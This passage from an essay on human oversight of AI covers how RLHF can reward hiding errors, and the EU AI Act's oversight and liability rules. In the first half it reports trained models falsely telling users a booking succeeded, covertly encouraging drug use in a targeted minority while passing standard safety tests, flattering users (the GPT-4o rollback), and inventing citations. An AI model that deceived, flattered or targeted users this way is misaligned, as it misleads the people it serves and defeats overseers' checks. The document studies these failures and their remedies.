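Reporting errors is best for the user, but RLHF rewards hiding them. With these values, that changes only if the rater thinks more than 83% of logs that show no errors come from runs with a hidden failure.

Suspicion causes problems too. In another of their examples, the software prints nothing when it succeeds, and a rater who distrusts missing output gives better ratings to long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means making the result worse in order to look good. They call the first problem deceptive inflation.

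Their main theorem says that when RLHF goes wrong because of incomplete information, at least one of these two problems must occur. The proof is short. Let *J* be the true average value of a way of behaving and *J*ₒ its average value as raters see it. Then

*J*ₒ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻,

where *E*⁺ is how much raters overestimate on average and *E*⁻ how much they underestimate. RLHF selects the behaviour with the highest *J*ₒ. If that behaviour is not truly the best, it has a higher *J*ₒ than the best one but a lower *J*, so *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. Either raters overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

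The theorem assumes that the same situation always looks the same to raters and that training has unlimited feedback. It describes where training leads, but doesn't show how far a real model gets in that direction or how much harm results. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that doesn't use a separate reward model.

### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that requires the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, but not intention, so selection during training is enough to produce it. Suppose a drafting assistant sometimes gets a dose wrong and doesn't always show its calculation. Doctors spot the error more often when they can see the calculation, so the wrong drafts they approve mostly lack one. If the developer trains on those approvals, wrong doses without a calculation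 become more common. This doesn't require the model to represent the doctor or have any goal that a wrong dose would serve.

A pure tool can therefore have this fault. Yudkowsky points out that a program must choose what to display, and RLHF shapes that choice partly by how answers affect readers. This happens during training, so the finished tool may do nothing except answer.

This also makes the fault hard to find by looking for bad intentions. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when given a certain cue, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model.

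### When users are the raters

Companies can collect ratings for free through a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons instead of paying raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on such ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Carroll and the other critics of the study by Wen and colleagues say that optimising for users' feedback clearly can create an incentive to mislead. They question only how much this happens with paid raters.

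In one setting, a user asked for a travel booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This case is similar to the hidden error log.

In a therapy-like setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the trained model identified them from cues in their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

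The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, not how common they are. Paid raters are also harder to exploit in one respect, because the model usually has no information about individual raters and can only use weaknesses that most of them share. An AI assistant in a hospital would not have this limit if it were given the name of the doctor who would read each draft. If it were also trained on the doctors' approvals, its errors could become concentrated among those who check least, and the hospital's average catch rate might barely change.

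### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call the tendency to agree with and flatter users sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

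The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody outside the company can test that explanation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

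Several tests had preceded the release:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could not have been much of a check, because it measured whether users liked the answers, which training had just optimised for. The only warning came from the experts, who judged the model on a different basis and had doubts about it.

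Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for how models should behave already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will test models for sycophancy before releasing them and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

Human judgement caught the problem only after release, when early use and users' feedback made it clear to OpenAI within two days that something was wrong. Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once many people compare their conversations, but a slightly wrong dose would not produce the same public reaction.

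### Signs in newer models

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested what users' ratings would now reward. They used instructions to create three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, one that put accuracy first and two that flattered, and compared them with the default version. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed back, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time and the default 59.6%. About 400 people then each discussed policy questions or improved emails with one of the four versions. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

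Training on those ratings would push a model away from the accurate version. It might not make the model increasingly flattering, because people rated the flattering versions no higher than the default. People who used the accurate version did not write better emails, so its advantage may be small in tasks where users rarely make factual mistakes.

Some models leave out warnings when the user wants a recommendation. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. At least 91.7% of each model's answers pointed out this limit when the request was academic, but at most 18.3% did when it asked for practical advice. In most cases, the models gave the warning after a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal reasoning. They were evidently able to give it,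 but a manager who asked only for advice would rarely have seen it.

The fault in the court cases was invented citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in post-trained models. Naboulsi also built an evaluator that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

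Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause of the fake citations, because a model might also produce them simply by following an instruction to cite sources. The other two studies have a similar limit, since none of the three changed the reward during training and observed the result. That experiment would settle the question for current models.

### Remedies

One remedy is to collect ratings later. A traveller who rates the booking assistant at the airport knows whether the ticket exists. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a faster version: raters judge a response in hindsight after seeing a simulated outcome. These ratings are only as good as the simulation. Real outcomes are also weak evidence about a single prescription, since many patients recover despite a wrong dose and some get worse despite a right one.

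Giving experts more time addresses the problem directly. Raters given 15 minutes per passage could have read it, but the same budget would then pay for a fifth as many ratings. Expertise alone is not enough, since wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

Developers can also have a second model criticise each response, or write tests for it, before the rater judges it. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors. In the closest test, Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant then more often steered users away from booking, which the filter did not detect. If a critic misses the same errors as the rater, training can still reward them. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to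 reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

Where a computer can check the result, as Lean does for proofs, developers can train a model without relying on reviewers' approval. But the check has to be complete. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, its programs became better at passing easy tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

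A correct answer also doesn't guarantee an explanation that helps a person judge it. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded explanations for leading readers to correct decisions. They showed volunteers short texts, half of them written by AI, with hints about what to look for, and recorded about 21,000 guesses about who had written each text. With hints from standard models, people were right 51.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. The researchers trained a simulator to predict these guesses and then rewarded a model according to

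1 + log(predicted probability that the reader decides correctly).

The logarithm penalizes hints that lead readers confidently to the wrong answer. In a new experiment, people who saw the resulting hints were right 63.7% of the time, at least eight percentage points more often than with hints from models trained on an AI judge's preferences or on the correctness of their own answers.

This repairs the fault most directly, because the reward depends on whether the reader is right rather than whether the reader is pleased. But it needs training cases with known answers, and it relies on a simulated reader that a model might learn to exploit under stronger training. The experiment also did not measure how often readers rejected the model's wrong answers, and catching those errors is the purpose of a human check.

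A last option is to keep the final reviewer's judgement out of training. For example, a hospital could forbid the vendor to train its drafting assistant on the doctors' approvals. The vendor would also have to avoid choosing between versions of the assistant by how often those doctors approve its drafts, since that also selects for approval, as OpenAI's user trial did. The vendor would lose a lot under this rule, because doctors' corrections are some of the best evidence of what the assistant gets wrong.

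Even keeping the doctors separate offers only partial protection. The people who judged answers for Wen and colleagues had not supplied the preferences that trained the model, but they fell for the same kinds of argument. The separation mainly preserves a way to measure the damage. Planted errors would not be enough for that, because they are picked by a person rather than produced by training. The hospital would also need specialists to recheck a random sample of approved drafts, with the full chart and no time limit, and count the errors the doctors had missed.

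## The human oversight rule in the EU AI Act and other ways to assign the duty

A hospital can choose to recheck approved drafts, but a law could also require it to show that its doctors' review works. The EU's AI Act goes part of the way by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems in Article 14. Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices, and Annex III covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and border control. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

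The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the drafting assistant, the vendor is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor is the operator.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including by giving it a suitable interface. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. Under the Act, human oversight therefore supplements a system that is already sound, whereas for tool AI it is usually the main safeguard.

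The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them into the system where that is feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. Together they must enable operators, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
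- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The second item applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. That describes tool AI, so the EU's legislators saw advice as a source of this risk and did not exempt systems that only advise.

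When a system identifies people at a distance, for example from camera images, two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks are sensible because pairs of monitors can rely on each other. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

A separate article, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to choose operators with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If an Annex III system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is being used.

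These articles cover much of what an operator needs, including competence, information and the authority to refuse. They don't mention time, although "necessary support" could include it, and they don't set a minimum share of errors that operators must catch. Providers have to document the system's expected accuracy, but a hospital could meet every requirement without knowing whether its doctors catch 90% of dangerous drafts or 10%.

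### When the rules start

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I. Recruitment software will therefore be covered first, and a prescribing assistant that counts as a medical device would probably be covered eight months later.

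Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. It also softens a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. People who oversee high-risk systems must still meet the stricter requirement of competence.

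### Awareness of automation bias as a legal duty

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name one. They see a mismatch because Article 14 makes the provider responsible for addressing the bias, but the provider controls only the interface and the instructions. Tiredness, workload, training and accountability also affect the bias, and the deployer controls most of these. For example, a vendor cannot stop a hospital from allowing only nine seconds to review each draft. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also act on the causes they control.

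Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may try to meet the duty with a notice alone. An on-screen warning that people tend to trust machines too much would be easy to add, but instructions did not prevent automation bias in the older experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier would require measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 says oversight must be effective. This reading is persuasive, but no court has confirmed it.

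Effective measures can make operators too distrustful. A provider worried about fines could design the system to make operators doubt its output, and they would then reject good advice as well as bad. The provider would look compliant, while the deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences.

Enforcement is the hardest part because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a careful person can make the same mistake. In some cases nobody agrees what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, yet an employer could reasonably judge the selection fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine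 the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps would have been strong evidence in a case like Cigna's.

Providers may lack information too. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff. It considers a company that builds a recruitment system on another firm's language model. The builder is legally responsible for the finished system, but the model's developer may keep details of the model secret. The builder then cannot fully explain the system to the employer, and the recruiter who reads the shortlist knows the least.

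### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan (not the Marc Green who wrote about the Tempe crash) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His 2021 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the first draft of the AI Act.

| What the documents emphasise | Number | His objection |
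|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | A token human role is enough to avoid the limit |
| A person's discretion to override | 14 | People often override in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual components rarely improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

His evidence shows errors in both directions. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Law enforcement is one of the fields in which Article 14 allows an exemption from checking by two people. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants that were based on risk scores, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

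Green also argues that the promise of a human check makes flawed systems acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges kept their discretion. The agency and the vendor can then blame the judge when a score is wrong. This is a serious objection to rules that require only human oversight, but it has less force against the final AI Act, which also regulates the system itself.

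The evidence on overriding is narrower than his conclusion. Much of it concerns predictions of what people will do, and operators cannot know the right answer to those when they decide. Doctors who see an extreme dose can recognise a mistake much more easily. A judge may also detain someone for reasons that the score does not measure, though that would not easily explain the racial differences.

Green would keep human judgement, but he wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants the algorithm. It would also take time, and a test before adoption could miss how operators become less attentive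 after months of reliable service.

The European Data Protection Supervisor raises similar doubts in its 2025 paper, which lists twelve mistaken assumptions. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and systems interact, and three are about how operators behave. The twelve include the beliefs that a system will hand over control in unusual situations, that explanations improve oversight, and that operators know what to do and want to do it.

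One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. Like a high approval rate, frequent agreement is weak evidence on its own. Still, the EDPS usefully concludes from such cases that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is acting autonomously and design the oversight accordingly.

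### Screeners who overrode a faulty score

The best evidence for human oversight of a government algorithm comes from a software fault in a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool, which the county gave them in August 2016, scores each report from 1 to 20 according to the child's predicted risk. If the score for predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

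The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the screeners did.

The screeners investigated 66% of the reports with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They therefore declined 43% of the mistaken flags, but this figure overstates how often they recognized the mistake, because they declined about a third of all flagged reports.

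The screeners did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Reports that should have had a mandatory flag were about as likely to lead to an investigation when the tool displayed a much lower score as when it displayed the flag. After the investigations, social workers offered services in more than half of the understated cases in that range, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners had apparently recognised real need.

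Their decisions also show that they used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterward a larger share of the investigations went to high-scoring reports.

The study looked back at real decisions, so it cannot isolate what made the check work. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several likely reasons. Screeners heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had time to look, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. The tool also showed only a score, not the inputs behind it, so screeners had to consult the records. New staff who have always had the score may do worse.

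Legislators could turn most of these conditions into rules. For instance, Article 26 could require access to the original records and a minimum time for review, instead of just "necessary support". The third condition would be harder to preserve, because fewer people each year have experience of working without the tool.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish, quoted by the EDPS, describes a "moral crumple zone" in which the nearest human operator absorbs the damage and the technological system is protected. The operator is the last to act, as in Tempe, while the people who set the staffing, the interface and the volume of work are further from the event. If courts and employers treat the operator's lapse as the whole explanation, the organisation has little reason to change anything.

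Freeing operators from liability, an obvious remedy, could also make them less careful. The 1996 experiment, in which accountable people checked more, gives this objection some support. A doctor who could never be at fault for signing a bad draft might well read drafts less closely.

Liability improves care only when the person is able to take more of it. A doctor who has nine seconds per draft cannot read more carefully, however large the penalty. They can refuse the work, reject most drafts to protect themselves, or sign the drafts and hope they are correct. Even when people have enough time, the threat of a penalty does not always make them careful, as the court sanctions on lawyers show.

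A better way to assign the duty is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose an AI assistant drafts 100,000 prescriptions a year, 100 of them with tenfold overdoses. If doctors spend another minute on each draft, at $120 an hour, the hospital pays $200,000. If they catch 50 more overdoses as a result, each costs $4,000 to prevent. If a maximum dose limit in the software costs $20,000 a year and blocks 90 of the overdoses, each costs about $220 to prevent. A law that makes the doctor pay for every overdose gives the vendor no reason to add the limit.

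The doctor may be best placed to prevent a different error. If a patient mentions a kidney problem that is not in the record, the doctor can take it into account but the software cannot. So it makes sense to hold operators responsible for what they control, such as reading the chart or watching the road, and companies responsible for the rest. The jury in the Benavides case divided the blame between Tesla and the driver in much this way.

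### Four other ways to assign the duty

Other laws and proposals place the duty differently:

| Rule | Who must foresee the harm | Who can usually prevent it most cheaply | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider, and the deployer once the system is in use | The provider for design faults, the deployer for lack of time or training | Provider or deployer, in fines |
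| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that makes the decision | The same organisation | The same organisation, in fines or compensation |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised company | The same company | The company in penalties, the insurer in compensation |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | The manufacturer for defects, the deployer for misuse | The manufacturer, even if it was careful |
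| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model's developer | The developer for the model's behaviour, the deployer for the access it grants | The developer |

For a large company, the AI Act's fines for breaking these articles can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to the state, so an injured person needs another law to get compensation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Ben Green points out that, read literally, the rule gives an organisation a reason to add a person who approves everything. Regulators have tried to close this gap. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the British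 regulator said it must be more than rubber-stamping.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding about a loan. A company that only supplies advice can therefore carry the duty. But, as with insurance appeals, this usually helps only people who discover the decision and challenge it.

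Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in taking the duty away from the operator. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. An authorised company is responsible to the regulator for that instead. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as having insurance, and must take over if the car signals them to with enough notice. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates an injured person first and can then claim against the manufacturer.

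This allocation suits the evidence from Tempe, because only the company can change every car at once. Supervised systems such as Tesla's would not qualify, so their drivers remain responsible. The Act also makes it an offence to market such systems in ways likely to confuse people about whether the car can drive itself. The scheme has not yet been tested, since the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

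The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers tool AI more directly. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems, except free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which would help in cases like Tesla's, where only the company held the crash data.

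A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If a defective assistant drafts an overdose and a doctor signs it without noticing, the patient can claim the full amount from the vendor, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. The vendor can still argue that the assistant was not defective, because nobody was entitled to expect safe drafts without a doctor's review. A breach of Article 14 could weaken that argument, since courts must presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

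The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would do little for a patient whose insurance claim was wrongly refused or a job applicant whom a recruitment system ranked too low. Physician-review laws and anti-discrimination rules matter more in those cases.

In the United States, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This suits agents well, because a company whose computers are broken into by another company's agent never agreed to supervise it, and the developer is best placed to know how such models behave. The draft would probably help less with tool AI, because a tool takes no action. If a tool suggests a wrong dose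 and a doctor signs it, a court could treat the dose as the doctor's action, and the patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.
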